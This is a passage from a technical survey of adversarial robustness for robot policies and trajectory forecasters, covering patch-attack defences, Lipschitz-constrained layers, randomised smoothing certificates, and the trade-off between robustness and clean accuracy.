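The transferred update nearly matched direct training in most rows, but it lowered clean success by up to 5.2 points. The π0 rows are a weaker test of transfer because both source updates start from the same clean model rather than from separately specialised ones.

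The OpenVLA rows also conflict with earlier figures. Xu and colleagues reported success rates under EDPA of 26.1% on Goal and 8.8% on Long after retraining on those suites, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues report 60.4% and 27.6% for the same defence. The clean success rates are identical, at 77.2% and 51.0%. The later study doesn't explain the difference, so it remains unclear how much either method protects OpenVLA.

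These patches were also optimised for the undefended models, which favours the defence. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues optimised new patches against each defended OpenVLA-OFT model for 50,000 steps, success with the transferred update fell from 95.4% to 81.2% on Goal and from 79.4% to 46.6% on Long. Success with direct training on the target fell similarly, to 85.4% and 43.8%. With 500 runs each, the transferred update's small lead on Long could easily be chance. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they re-optimised their test patches after retraining. If they didn't, their results probably overstate the protection against an attacker who knows about the defence.

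A transferred update also protects only against the kinds of attack that its source training covered. On OpenVLA under AGSD, updates from Xu and colleagues' defence gave success rates of 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long. SARF updates, combined in the same way, gave 71.8% and 43.2%.

### Trials on a real robot arm

Zhang, Yang and colleagues repeated the test with printed EDPA patches and a π0 model controlling a PiPER tabletop arm. They ran 100 trials for each task and condition, varying the object positions and camera angles. For each task, they used an update made from two of the other tasks. The table again gives success rates in per cent.

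| Task | No patch, undefended | Patch, undefended | Patch, transferred update | Patch, trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82 | 29 | 55 | 59 |
| Open drawer | 70 | 22 | 47 | 50 |
| Stack cube | 64 | 18 | 41 | 43 |
| Long task | 56 | 12 | 40 | 42 |
| Average | 68.0 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 |

Over 400 trials, the transferred update raised the number of successes under the patch from 81 to 183, too large a gain to be chance. This recovered a little over half of the successes lost to the attack. Direct training achieved 11 more successes than the transferred update in 400 trials, a difference well within chance. A single source update, which had worked well in simulation, raised average success only to 27.5%.

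The study reports clean success on the arm only for the undefended model, so the gap between 45.8% and 68.0% may come partly from the patch and partly from the update impairing normal operation. In simulation, the update lowered π0's clean success by 1.0 point on Goal and 5.2 points on Long. Trials with the update but no patch would separate the two causes.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues had earlier run 100 trials on each of three tasks with the same kind of arm and a printed AGSD patch. The undefended model succeeded in 72.0% of trials without the patch and 23.0% with it. With the patch, Xu and colleagues' defence succeeded in 40.7% of trials and SARF in 65.0%. In simulation, the undefended OpenVLA had never succeeded under AGSD, and Xu and colleagues' defence had rarely done so. Printed patches therefore seem to do less damage than patches pasted into simulated images, perhaps because their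 angle and distance from the camera change. A defence can thus look better in a physical test than it would against the strongest digital attack.

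## Methods that guarantee a bound: constrained layers and randomised smoothing

A penalty alone cannot guarantee a bound that holds for every input, including inputs no attack has tried. One way to guarantee such a bound is to restrict the network's weights so that its Lipschitz constant cannot exceed a known value. Another is to leave the network unchanged and average its forecasts over many noisy copies of the history.

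### Limiting how far each layer can stretch

Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm, the matrix's largest singular value. Each layer then has norm 1, and with activation functions such as ReLU, the layer-product bound limits the network's Lipschitz constant to 1. *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2022) credits the method to Miyato and colleagues (2018).

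Computing all the singular values after every training step would be slow, so the method uses power iteration. It starts from a random unit vector $v$ and repeats

$$u = \frac{Wv}{\|Wv\|}, \qquad v \leftarrow \frac{W^\top u}{\|W^\top u\|}.$$

Each round turns $v$ towards the direction that $W$ stretches most, and $\|Wv\|$ approaches the largest singular value from below. The two-position encoder used earlier to explain the penalty has a weight matrix with rows $(8, 2)$ and $(6, -2)$. If $v$ starts as $(1, 1)$ scaled to unit length, the successive estimates are 7.62, 9.99 and 10.01, and the last is correct to two decimals. Dividing $W$ by 7.62 would leave a matrix that still stretches some vectors by a factor of 1.31, so a guarantee needs a converged value for the final weights.

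A Lipschitz constant of 1 is too small for forecasting. A simple forecaster continues the straight line through the last two positions, half a second apart, for twelve more steps. Its constant is about 38 over all twelve predicted positions and about 17.7 for the last one alone. A network with a constant of 1 could not reproduce even this forecast in metres. The designer can multiply the network's output by a larger constant, but has to choose that constant in advance.

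Constraining only the encoder of a ReLU network does not rule out any forecaster, because the decoder can scale the features back up, as it can with the feature-distance penalty. Guaranteeing a bound for the forecast requires constraining the decoder too.

Transformers such as AgentFormer raise a further problem, because dividing the weight matrices by their norms does not give ordinary self-attention a finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. Luo and colleagues call constraining this constant in transformers an open research problem. They describe a recent attempt, JaSMin, which penalises the sensitivity of the softmax, the function that turns dot products into attention weights. For weights $P$, the softmax's matrix of derivatives is $\mathrm{diag}(P) - PP^\top$. Its norm is 0.5 for two weights of 0.5, but only about 0.02 for weights of 0.99 and 0.01. The penalty therefore favours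 attention that hardly changes when the dot products do, but it acts only on the inputs used in training.

### Orthogonal layers and learned bounds

Spectral normalisation sets the largest singular value to 1, but the others can be much smaller. After normalisation, the two-position encoder has singular values of 1 and 0.28, so it shrinks some differences between histories to 28% of their size. If five such layers all shrank the same direction, less than 0.2% of the difference would remain. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length because all its singular values are 1.

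The Björck iteration can make a matrix $W$ orthogonal by repeatedly replacing it with $1.5\,W - 0.5\,WW^\top W$ until it stops changing. Each round turns a singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, which leaves 1 unchanged and raises 0.28 to 0.99 in five rounds. The activation functions can still lose information, since ReLU sets all negative numbers to zero. Liu and colleagues report that constrained networks often fall short of their permitted constant for this reason. They also report that Anil and colleagues proposed reducing the gap with an activation function based on sorting, which doesn't change a vector's length.

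Liu and colleagues' own method learns the bound during training instead of fixing it in advance. Each layer $i$ has a trainable limit $c_i$, kept positive by a smooth function, and the network scales down any row of the weight matrix whose absolute values add up to more than this limit. With a limit of 5, the row $(8, 2)$ becomes $(4, 1)$ and the row $(6, -2)$ becomes $(3.75, -1.25)$. Training then minimises

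$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \alpha \prod_i c_i,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary loss and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The pressure towards a small constant is soft, but the final product of limits is a true upper bound for every input. Row sums also suit an attacker who may shift each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, because they bound the largest change in any output directly, without the factor of $\sqrt{8}$ that a Euclidean bound needs for a four-position history.

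Liu and colleagues tested the method on networks that represent shapes, not trajectories. Each network takes a point and a latent code and returns the point's signed distance from the surface of a shape. A small change to the code should change the shape only a little. When they attacked the codes of handwritten digits with a single gradient step, the signed distance changed by 0.06 on average and 0.34 at most for a standard network, compared with 0.03 and 0.16 for theirs. In one example, the constraint slowed training by 13%. It adds no computation when the trained network is used, because the scaled weights can be stored.

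They also compared several other ways to write the regulariser. Summing the squared layer norms, as an earlier method did, required a new $\alpha$ whenever the number of layers changed. The logarithm of the product has no lower limit, and in one run that minimised it, a layer's constant was still falling after a week of training. Fixing every layer's constant at 1 and learning a single multiplier at the end failed to find a good solution even on a simple shape.

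### Penalties on slopes at the training points

Many methods try to keep the Lipschitz constant small by penalising the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm of this matrix over all inputs, but a training loss can include only sampled inputs, so the slope can remain large elsewhere. For example, Liu and colleagues penalised the slope at codes of 1/3 and 2/3 in a network that morphs a circle into a cat as its code goes from 1 to 0. The network became perfectly flat at those two codes and made the entire change between 0 and 1/3.

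Comparing features with and without random noise is a cheap approximation to such a penalty. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* gives the relation

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\|^2 \approx \sigma^2\,\|J_f(X)\|_F^2,$$

where the Frobenius norm $\|J_f\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared slopes. This extends the result for linear encoders, mentioned with stability training, to small changes in nonlinear ones. *Unrolled gradients in disguise* (2026) goes further and treats a noise loss as equivalent to penalising the Lipschitz constant itself, because the Frobenius and spectral norms of a matrix bound each other. That argument works at one input. It doesn't turn an average over training inputs into a maximum over all inputs.

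The noise has an advantage over an adversarial perturbation because it covers all directions equally. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) points out that adversarial training suppresses the slope along a worst-case direction, so sensitivity can move to other directions. In the two-position encoder, a training step against one perturbation left the response to another unchanged, which is a mild version of this effect.

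Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, use a hinge penalty that applies only when the feature distance exceeds a chosen constant $L$ times the input distance. Below that limit, shrinking the features further does not reduce the penalty. They also prove that if a classifier's decision cannot change while the features move by at most $r$, and the encoder has local Lipschitz constant $L$, then the decision cannot change while the input moves by at most $r/L$. With $r = 0.3$ and $L = 2$, the safe distance is 0.15. But the proof needs a true bound on the encoder, which training does not guarantee because it compares each image with only one noisy copy at a time.

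In their test on three image datasets, the penalised encoder was most robust when combined with a classifier that picks the nearest of a few stored prototypes. The prototype classifier without the penalty came next, ahead of the penalised encoder with an ordinary final layer. Smooth features therefore helped most when the part after the encoder was also robust, which fits the earlier analysis of decoders. The test used a single-step gradient attack, so it provides little evidence about robustness to stronger attacks.

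In *Robust Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning via Local Lipschitzness*, Memarian, Hashemi and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of penalty to imitation learning a year before RobustTraj. They trained simulated robots to copy demonstrations, using a policy that chose actions and a discriminator that tried to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations. For each observed state, they used projected gradient ascent to find the small perturbation that most changed the output of one of these networks, and penalised that change. RobustTraj instead penalises changes in encoder features.

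On three simulated walking and running robots, the penalised policies outperformed both standard policies and policies trained with noise when the test observations contained Gaussian noise. Memarian and colleagues also measured each policy's average sensitivity to random perturbations on 3,840 states, and lower sensitivity was associated with better performance at a similar noise level. These averages are not Lipschitz constants, and the tests included no adversarial perturbations.

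Their theorem also has a narrower scope. It shows that a smooth reward leads to a smooth value function, which estimates future reward, if the sum of the powers $(\gamma C)^k$ is finite. Here $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $C$ limits how much the effect of a change in state can grow per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the sum is 100 for $C = 1$ but infinite for $C = 1.02$. A smooth value function doesn't guarantee a smooth policy, because the best action can switch when two actions have nearly equal value, as with the planners that choose from a list.

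Direct Jacobian penalties can make training unstable. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) penalised the change in an image denoiser's output when its input moved in a chosen direction. Training diverged for every penalty weight tried above 0.0005. At 0.0005, image quality worsened, with the FID rising from 59 to about 65.

### Contractive diffusion policies

For diffusion models, one can also regularise the sampler that turns random noise into an action. *Contractive Diffusion Policies* (Abyaneh, Morissette and colleagues, 2026) encourages paths that start from different noise to move closer together during sampling. In a simple contracting process, $da/dt = -2a$, two points that start 1 apart are 0.14 apart after one unit of time.

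In general, a process contracts if the average of its Jacobian and the Jacobian's transpose has only negative eigenvalues. Abyaneh and colleagues estimate the largest eigenvalue of the learned part with three or four rounds of power iteration, and add a loss that discourages large values. They keep the loss mild because strong contraction could merge different good actions into one.

The penalty raised the average score on simulated control tasks from 61.2 to 65.7. On simulated manipulation tasks, it raised average success from 64% to 78% with one network design, but only from 88% to 90% with a stronger one. With the stronger design, it lowered success on one image-based task from 88% to 82%. The advantage was larger with a tenth of the training data. On a real arm, with 20 runs per task, the contractive policy solved three of four tasks and generally did better than the policy it was based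 on. The penalty made training take 10% to 20% longer.

These experiments did not attack the observations, and the theory keeps the observed state fixed. A sampler's output can depend very little on its starting noise and still depend strongly on the condition. For example, the process $da/dt = -2a + 100s$ contracts just as fast as the one above, but after one unit of time a change of 0.1 in the condition $s$ moves the action by 4.3.

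Contraction could still prevent feature changes from building up over the denoising steps. In the earlier recurrence for diffusion decoders, with $A = 1.1$ and $B = 0.4$, the bound reached 22.9 times the feature change after twenty steps. If contraction reduced $A$, the factor on the existing deviation, to 0.8, the bound would never exceed $0.4/(1-0.8) = 2$ times the feature change. However, the penalty does not restrict $B$, the direct effect of the features, and Abyaneh and colleagues list sensitivity to the state as future work.

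### Why averaging over noise limits the slope

Randomised smoothing replaces a forecast by its average over noisy copies of the history. For one coordinate $f_j$ of the forecast,

$$g(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X + \nu)\big], \qquad \nu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose $f_j$ always lies in an interval of length $B$ with midpoint $m$. Moving $X$ has the same effect as moving the centre of the Gaussian, so one can differentiate the Gaussian density instead of the network. In the direction of a unit vector $u$, this gives

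$$u \cdot \nabla g(X) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot\nu)\,f_j(X+\nu)\big] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot\nu)\,(f_j(X+\nu) - m)\big].$$

Subtracting $m$ changes nothing because $u \cdot \nu$ averages to zero. The difference $f_j - m$ is at most $B/2$ in size, and the average absolute value of $u\cdot\nu$ is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Therefore

$$|u \cdot \nabla g(X)| \le \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{B}{2}\cdot\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} = \frac{B}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}.$$

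With a range of 20 metres and noise of 0.5 metres, the Lipschitz constant is at most about 16. If the whole history changes by 0.5 metres in Euclidean length, the average moves by at most 8 metres. The constant cannot be lowered without knowing more about the network, because if the forecast jumps by 20 metres at $X$, the average has this slope there.

The derivation doesn't require the original network to be smooth, so it applies even to planners that switch abruptly between candidate paths. However, the average may not be a sensible path. If the planner swerves left around an obstacle for half the noisy copies and right for the other half, the average path leads straight into the obstacle.

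A bound of eight metres may still be useful, since the straight-line forecaster is about as sensitive. Its constant for the last position is 17.7, so the same change in history could move its six-second forecast by 8.8 metres. The attacker in the RobustTraj experiments is a more serious problem, because it may shift each coordinate by 0.5 metres. Over eight coordinates, the shift can reach a Euclidean length of 1.41 metres, which raises the bound to 22.6 metres. That exceeds the full range of the output, so the bound guarantees nothing.

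In practice, one also has to estimate the average from a finite number of copies. With 100 copies and a range of 20 metres, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error at 2.7 metres with 95% confidence, although the actual error is usually much smaller when the forecasts agree.

### Certified bounds for pedestrian forecasts

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, use a sharper result that takes the distribution of the noisy forecasts into account. If an event has probability $p$ under the noise around $X$, then after a change of Euclidean length at most $R$ its probability is still at least

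$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - R/\sigma\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian. For example, if 90% of the noisy forecasts lie left of some line and $R = \sigma$, at least 61% still do so after the attack.

They apply this to the mean and the median. For the mean, they clip each output coordinate to its range in the training data, but the median needs no such range. With $R = 0.1$ metres and $\sigma = 0.4$ metres, the attacked median must lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the noisy forecasts for the clean history. With $\sigma = 0.08$ metres, the limits are the 11th and 89th percentiles. In their tests, the median gave considerably tighter bounds than the mean.

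Bahari and colleagues tested three pedestrian predictors that observe nine positions and forecast the next 4.8 seconds. A filter removes some of the added noise before each forecast. The table gives errors at the last forecast position, in metres. The certified error is the distance from the true position to the farthest point the bound permits.

| Model | Original error | Smoothed error | Certified error |
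|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| AutoBot | 1.14 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| EqMotion | 1.12 | 1.14 | 2.07 |

The certificates are useful but cover only small attacks. The limit of 0.1 metres applies to the whole history of one pedestrian, which has 18 coordinates, so an attacker who shifts them all equally can move each by only 2.4 centimetres. Certifying against changes to every pedestrian in the scene widened EqMotion's bound from 0.99 to 1.21 metres. The filter had a larger effect, reducing the bound from 1.20 to 0.78 metres at a smoothed error of 1.2 metres.

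These bounds are proven rather than inferred from failed attacks, but the proof applies to the exact mean or median. Bahari and colleagues estimate that value from 100 noisy copies of the input, and their algorithm does not account for sampling error. Processing the 100 copies took less than 0.1 seconds on one graphics card.

For models that generate several futures, the smoothing procedure uses only the forecast nearest the truth from each noisy copy. With 20 futures, EqMotion's error fell to 0.39 metres and its bound to 0.51 metres. A car can't do this on the road, because choosing the nearest forecast requires knowing the true future. The result certifies only the best-of-20 score, not the other 19 forecasts.

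### Two definitions of a robust forecast

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, address that gap by separating two definitions of robustness. Under "robustness for the optimal prediction", the best of $k$ forecasts must stay within a distance $s$ of the true future. Under "robustness for all possible predictions", every forecast must do so. They add noise to the history many times and estimate the probability $p$ that the chosen condition holds. If a lower confidence limit $\underline{p}$ exceeds one half, the certified radius is

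$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}).$$

This follows from the result above because $R$ is the largest change that keeps the probability at one half or more. With $\sigma = 0.4$ metres and $\underline{p} = 0.9$, the radius is 0.51 metres.

The certificate is proven, apart from a small chance of sampling error, but it guarantees fairly little. At the edge of the radius, up to half of the noisy forecasts may fail the condition. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the single path returned by the method stays within $s$ of the truth. Because the condition refers to the true future, computing a certificate requires recorded data in which that future is already known.

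Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested four pedestrian predictors, including AgentFormer and MID, the diffusion model of Gu and colleagues. For the best-of-20 definition, they used 10,000 noisy copies and an ADE threshold of 2 metres on the ETH/UCY dataset. That threshold is generous, since a forecast that halves the speed of someone walking at 1.3 metres per second has an ADE of only 1.7 metres. The share of certified cases fell gradually as the radius grew, then dropped to zero at the largest radius the sample size allows, about 3.2 times $\sigma$. Until then, it exceeded the share of cases in which the original models withstood a PGD attack.

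Smoothing sometimes improved clean accuracy as well. AgentFormer's best-of-20 ADE fell from 0.28 to 0.14 metres with noise of 0.1 metres, but rose to 0.41 metres with noise of 1 metre. The improvement may come mostly from clustering rather than noise. The method generates 20 forecasts for each noisy copy, groups all the forecasts into 20 clusters and uses one from each cluster, which should cover the possible futures better than 20 random draws. Clustering the same number of forecasts without noise would separate the two effects.

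The stricter definition has much less evidence behind it. For ETH/UCY, the study gives radii for one pedestrian in one scene, with noise of 0.3 metres:

| Smoothed model | $s$ = 2 m | $s$ = 3 m | $s$ = 4 m | $s$ = 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MID | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AgentFormer | none | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| MemoNet | none | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.56 |

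At this noise level, 0.73 metres is the most that can be certified with 1,000 noisy copies, so Trajectron++ and MID might do better with more copies. AgentFormer needs a large threshold because it encourages varied forecasts, some of which are bound to be far from what happened. A 5-metre threshold would accept even a forecast that the walking pedestrian above stands still, which has an ADE of 3.4 metres. "All" is also approximate, because a noisy copy passes if we can be confident that at least 99% of its forecasts are safe, which in practice allows about one unsafe forecast in 1,000.

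The definitions let every pedestrian's history change by the full radius, but the theorem limits the combined change. If four pedestrians' histories all change by the same amount, a certified radius of 0.73 metres therefore allows each to change by only about 0.37 metres.

### An attack test on vehicle forecasts

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, by Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, tested smoothing on vehicle trajectory prediction but did not compute certificates. It used Trajectron++ and ADAPT on the datasets L-GAP, recorded in a driving simulator, and rounD, recorded at German roundabouts. The attacker changed the car's controls so that the altered history stayed drivable.

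The defence averages forecasts over 20 noisy copies. It adds noise either to the positions or to the controls, and if it changes the controls, it recomputes the path from them. The table shows the ADE in metres for noise equivalent to 0.25 metres, the level that usually worked best. Each row shows one of the better settings for that model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Noise added to | Clean, before → after | Attack up to 1 m, before → after |
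|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Positions | 0.47 → 0.47 | 2.06 → 2.02 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Controls | 1.17 → 1.16 | 2.95 → 1.43 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Positions | 0.12 → 0.34 | 6.34 → 2.71 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Controls, also in training | 0.12 → 0.38 | 6.34 → 1.10 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Controls | 0.54 → 0.49 | 0.75 → 0.57 |

The benefit of smoothing ranges from 2% to more than 80%, and the wrong kind of noise can increase the error. For Trajectron++ on rounD, adding noise to the controls equivalent to 1 metre, without training on it, raised the error under the weakest attack from 4.99 to 10.60 metres. Trajectron++'s error on rounD without an attack also rose at least 2.6-fold in every setting, contrary to the abstract's claim that smoothing doesn't compromise accuracy in that case.

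Schumann and colleagues don't specify whether the attack accounted for the averaging, and some results suggest that it did not do so well. For the smoothed ADAPT on L-GAP, the error was 1.51 metres when the attacker could move positions by up to 0.25 metres, but 1.43 metres when the limit was 1 metre. A well-optimised attack cannot do less harm with a higher limit, because it could always use the smaller perturbation. The smoothed model may therefore be less robust than the table suggests.

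Some of the lost accuracy may come from the way the method averages whole sets of forecasts, sample by sample. If the samples are randomly ordered draws, the average mixes left turns with right turns, and averaging 20 copies reduces the spread between samples by a factor of about 4.5. A model whose outputs keep a fixed order, with one always representing the left turn, would be less affected.

### Guarantees and costs compared

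The methods differ most in what they guarantee and in whether the cost falls on training or on each forecast:

| Method | Guaranteed for untested perturbations | Training cost | Cost per forecast | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-distance penalty | Nothing | Almost none beyond adversarial training | None | Lower estimate at one perturbation per scene |
| Constrained layers | A Lipschitz bound for the constrained part | 13% slower in one test by Liu and colleagues | None | Can be far too loose, because it multiplies layer norms |
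| Jacobian and contraction penalties | Nothing | 10–20% longer for Abyaneh and colleagues | None | Estimates at training points |
| Randomised smoothing | A bound on the smoothed output, or a certified radius | None required | 20 to 10,000 noisy copies | Tight for what it assumes, but often for small attacks or generous thresholds |

Smoothing is the only approach here with certificates for trajectories, and it works with existing models, including transformers. But the certificates for several predicted futures depend on knowing the true future, so they are better suited to comparing models before deployment than to protecting a car on the road. Constrained layers would give a guarantee with no extra computation per forecast, but only if the decoder is also constrained and the permitted Lipschitz constant is large enough for extrapolation.

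The feature-distance penalty could also make smoothing more effective. A median certificate is tighter when the noisy forecasts agree more closely, and an encoder that reacts less to small changes may bring them closer together. Zhang, Jin and colleagues smoothed an ordinary AgentFormer. Smoothing two RobustTraj versions of it, one trained with the penalty and one without, would show whether the penalty improves the certified bounds as well as the results under attack.

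## Robustness against clean accuracy: arguments and measurements

A useful forecaster has to be sensitive to the observed history, because small differences in a car's last few positions can mean large differences in its position six seconds later. A defence that removes too much of this sensitivity makes clean forecasts worse. In the RobustTraj experiments, increasing the weight on the feature-distance penalty raised the clean error and hardly changed the robust error. Every weight tested still gave a lower clean error than adversarial training without the penalty.

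### How sensitive a forecast has to be

The straight-line forecaster from earlier sections extrapolates from the last two positions. If these are $x_1$ and $x_2$, half a second apart, its forecast for six seconds ahead is

$$\hat{y} = x_2 + 12\,(x_2 - x_1) = 13x_2 - 12x_1.$$

An attacker who can shift each position by $\varepsilon$ can therefore move the forecast by $25\varepsilon$. For example, shifting the earlier position back and the later one forward by 0.5 metres each makes the car appear to go 2 metres per second faster. This adds 12 metres over six seconds, and the shift in the later position adds another 0.5 metres, so the forecast moves by 12.5 metres.

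An ordinary trained network is about as fragile as the straight-line forecast. Cao and colleagues report that mini-AgentFormer without any defence has a final-position error of 4.41 metres on clean data, 13.08 metres with shifts of up to 0.5 metres and 20.15 metres with shifts of up to 1 metre. The same shifts would move the straight-line forecast by 12.5 and 25 metres along each axis. The network's errors are for the best of five samples, so individual samples may move further.

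Suppose a defence reduces the sensitivity from 25 to 5, so that the same attack moves the forecast by only 2.5 metres. If the car is really going 2 metres per second faster, its forecast also moves by at most 2.5 metres, although the car ends up 12.5 metres further on. Either this forecast or the one for the slower car must then be wrong by at least 5 metres, even without an attack.

A longer history allows a better compromise. With four positions, the first and last 1.5 seconds apart, the line through those two gives the forecast $5x_4 - 4x_1$, which has a sensitivity of 9. It is still exact for a car at constant speed. But if a car brakes at 2 m/s² throughout the history and then holds its speed, this forecast overshoots by 9 metres, while the forecast from the last two positions overshoots by 3. The less sensitive forecaster loses accuracy only when the speed changes, which is often when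 a good forecast matters most for planning.

An adversarially trained model may learn to discount changes in observed speed, because half-metre shifts in the observed positions can create a false change of 2 m/s within half a second. Braking at 2 m/s² changes the speed by only 1 m/s in that time.

### The midpoint bound

Some robust error is unavoidable for any model that outputs a single forecast. Suppose two histories, $X_a$ and $X_b$, differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in every coordinate, and their true futures, $Y_a$ and $Y_b$, are a distance $D$ apart. The midpoint $M$ is within $\varepsilon$ of both histories, so the attacker can turn either one into $M$. By the triangle inequality, the forecast for $M$ satisfies

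$$\|\hat{Y}(M) - Y_a\| + \|\hat{Y}(M) - Y_b\| \ge D,$$

so it is wrong by at least $D/2$ for one of the two cars. No choice of architecture, training method or Lipschitz constant changes this.

When cars move at constant speed and the forecast uses four observed positions, the attacker can hide a speed difference of $4\varepsilon/1.5$ metres per second. The section on driving benchmarks gives an example with $\varepsilon = 1$, in which the two cars travel at 10 and 12.67 metres per second. Six seconds later the cars are $18\varepsilon$ apart, so the last position of a single forecast must be wrong by at least $9\varepsilon$ for one of them. The minimum error is therefore 4.5 metres for shifts of 0.5 metres and 9 metres for shifts of 1 metre.

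The line through the first and last positions achieves this minimum and makes no clean error on these cars. The bound therefore limits robustness but does not show that robustness reduces accuracy. In this example, the loss of accuracy comes from cars that change speed.

Under best-of-$K$ scoring, which the driving benchmarks use, a model can avoid the bound by forecasting both futures. If the possible futures fill an interval of length $D$, $K$ evenly spaced forecasts can reduce the largest best-of-$K$ error to $D/(2K)$. With $D = 18$ metres, the largest error is 1.8 metres with five forecasts, compared with 9 metres with one.

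This probably helps to explain why RobustTraj's final errors under 1-metre attacks, 5.48 metres for AgentFormer and 7.59 for mini-AgentFormer, are below 9 metres. The dataset may also include few pairs of histories as difficult as this one. Covering a range of speeds has drawbacks. In the example, a planner would also receive a forecast up to 16.2 metres from the truth. Using samples to cover different speeds also leaves fewer to cover different turns, which can raise the best-of-five error on clean data.

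### The dispute over image classifiers

Image-classification researchers disagree about whether increasing robustness must reduce accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang et al., 2019) splits a classifier's robust error into the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack and the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a point where its answer changes.

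*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* gives an example in which the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between intervals of width $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier makes no clean errors, but every number is within $\varepsilon$ of an interval with the other label, so an attack that shifts inputs by up to $\varepsilon$ can make it fail on every input. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. It therefore has half the robust error of the perfect classifier, but also half the clean accuracy.

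They derive the defence TRADES, which came up in the section on driving benchmarks. It adds a penalty on output differences to the clean loss, and the penalty's weight controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. When they raised the weight from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR10, accuracy under attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, accuracy under attack rose from 91.1% to 95.7%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points. They also tested the stability training of Zheng and colleagues, which uses random noise in place of an attack. On CIFAR10, it kept 94.6% clean accuracy but only 0.15% accuracy under attack.

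*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that in some tasks the conflict between robustness and accuracy remains even with unlimited data. In its example, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of $d$ further features is Gaussian noise with variance 1, shifted by $\eta = 3/\sqrt{d}$ towards the label. These weak features are nearly useless individually, but their average gives the right label more than 99% of the time. With 10,000 weak features, $\eta$ is 0.03, and an attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 towards the opposite label gives the weak features exactly the distribution they would have under that label.

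After the attack, an input on which the strong feature is right looks the same as a clean input with the opposite label on which the strong feature is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer, so it can be right about only one of them. The strong feature is right on 95% of inputs, 19 times as often as it is wrong, so a classifier with clean error $\delta$ has an accuracy of at most $19\delta$ under attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature has 95% in both cases.

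The driving example has a similar structure. Average speed over the whole history corresponds to the strong feature, because it is harder to fake, and a speed change between two positions to a weak one.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) reply that real image classes do not overlap like this. In CIFAR10, any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some colour value, and the usual attack can change each value by only 0.031. The attack therefore cannot turn two such images into the same image. They found similar gaps in three other datasets, after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images from two of them.

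When there are gaps between classes, a classifier can provably be both accurate and robust. One such classifier measures the distance from an image to the nearest possible member of each class and picks the closest class. If classes are at least 0.2 apart and an attacker moves an image by 0.05, the image is still within 0.05 of its own class and at least 0.15 from every other. These distances change no faster than the image does, so the classifier is based on a function with a small local Lipschitz constant. The proof does not cover the example of Tsipras and colleagues, where the Gaussians overlap, or the stripes example, where the classes touch.

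Training may not be able to find this classifier, since it needs the distance to every possible dog or cat, and a training set contains only some of them. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) shows that even a linear classifier needs examples near the edge of each class to be as robust as possible, though not to be accurate. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning and emphasises the amount of training data. Tsipras and colleagues add that, even where a perfect classifier exists, today's networks may get some of their accuracy from features that an attacker can manipulate, which robust training stops them from using.

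The measurements by Yang and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR10, adversarial training reached 99.8% clean accuracy on training images but 83.5% on test images, where ordinary training reached 93.8%. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, reduced this gap. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR10, it helped TRADES but slightly lowered the other two robust methods' accuracy under attack. The best clean accuracy of any robust method on CIFAR10 was 86.4%, still about seven points below ordinary training.

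### What carries over to forecasting

Speeds vary continuously, so driving histories have no gaps like those between image classes. Nearly every history therefore has a neighbour within $2\varepsilon$ that leads to a different future. The size of the difference depends on how quickly the true future changes with the history.

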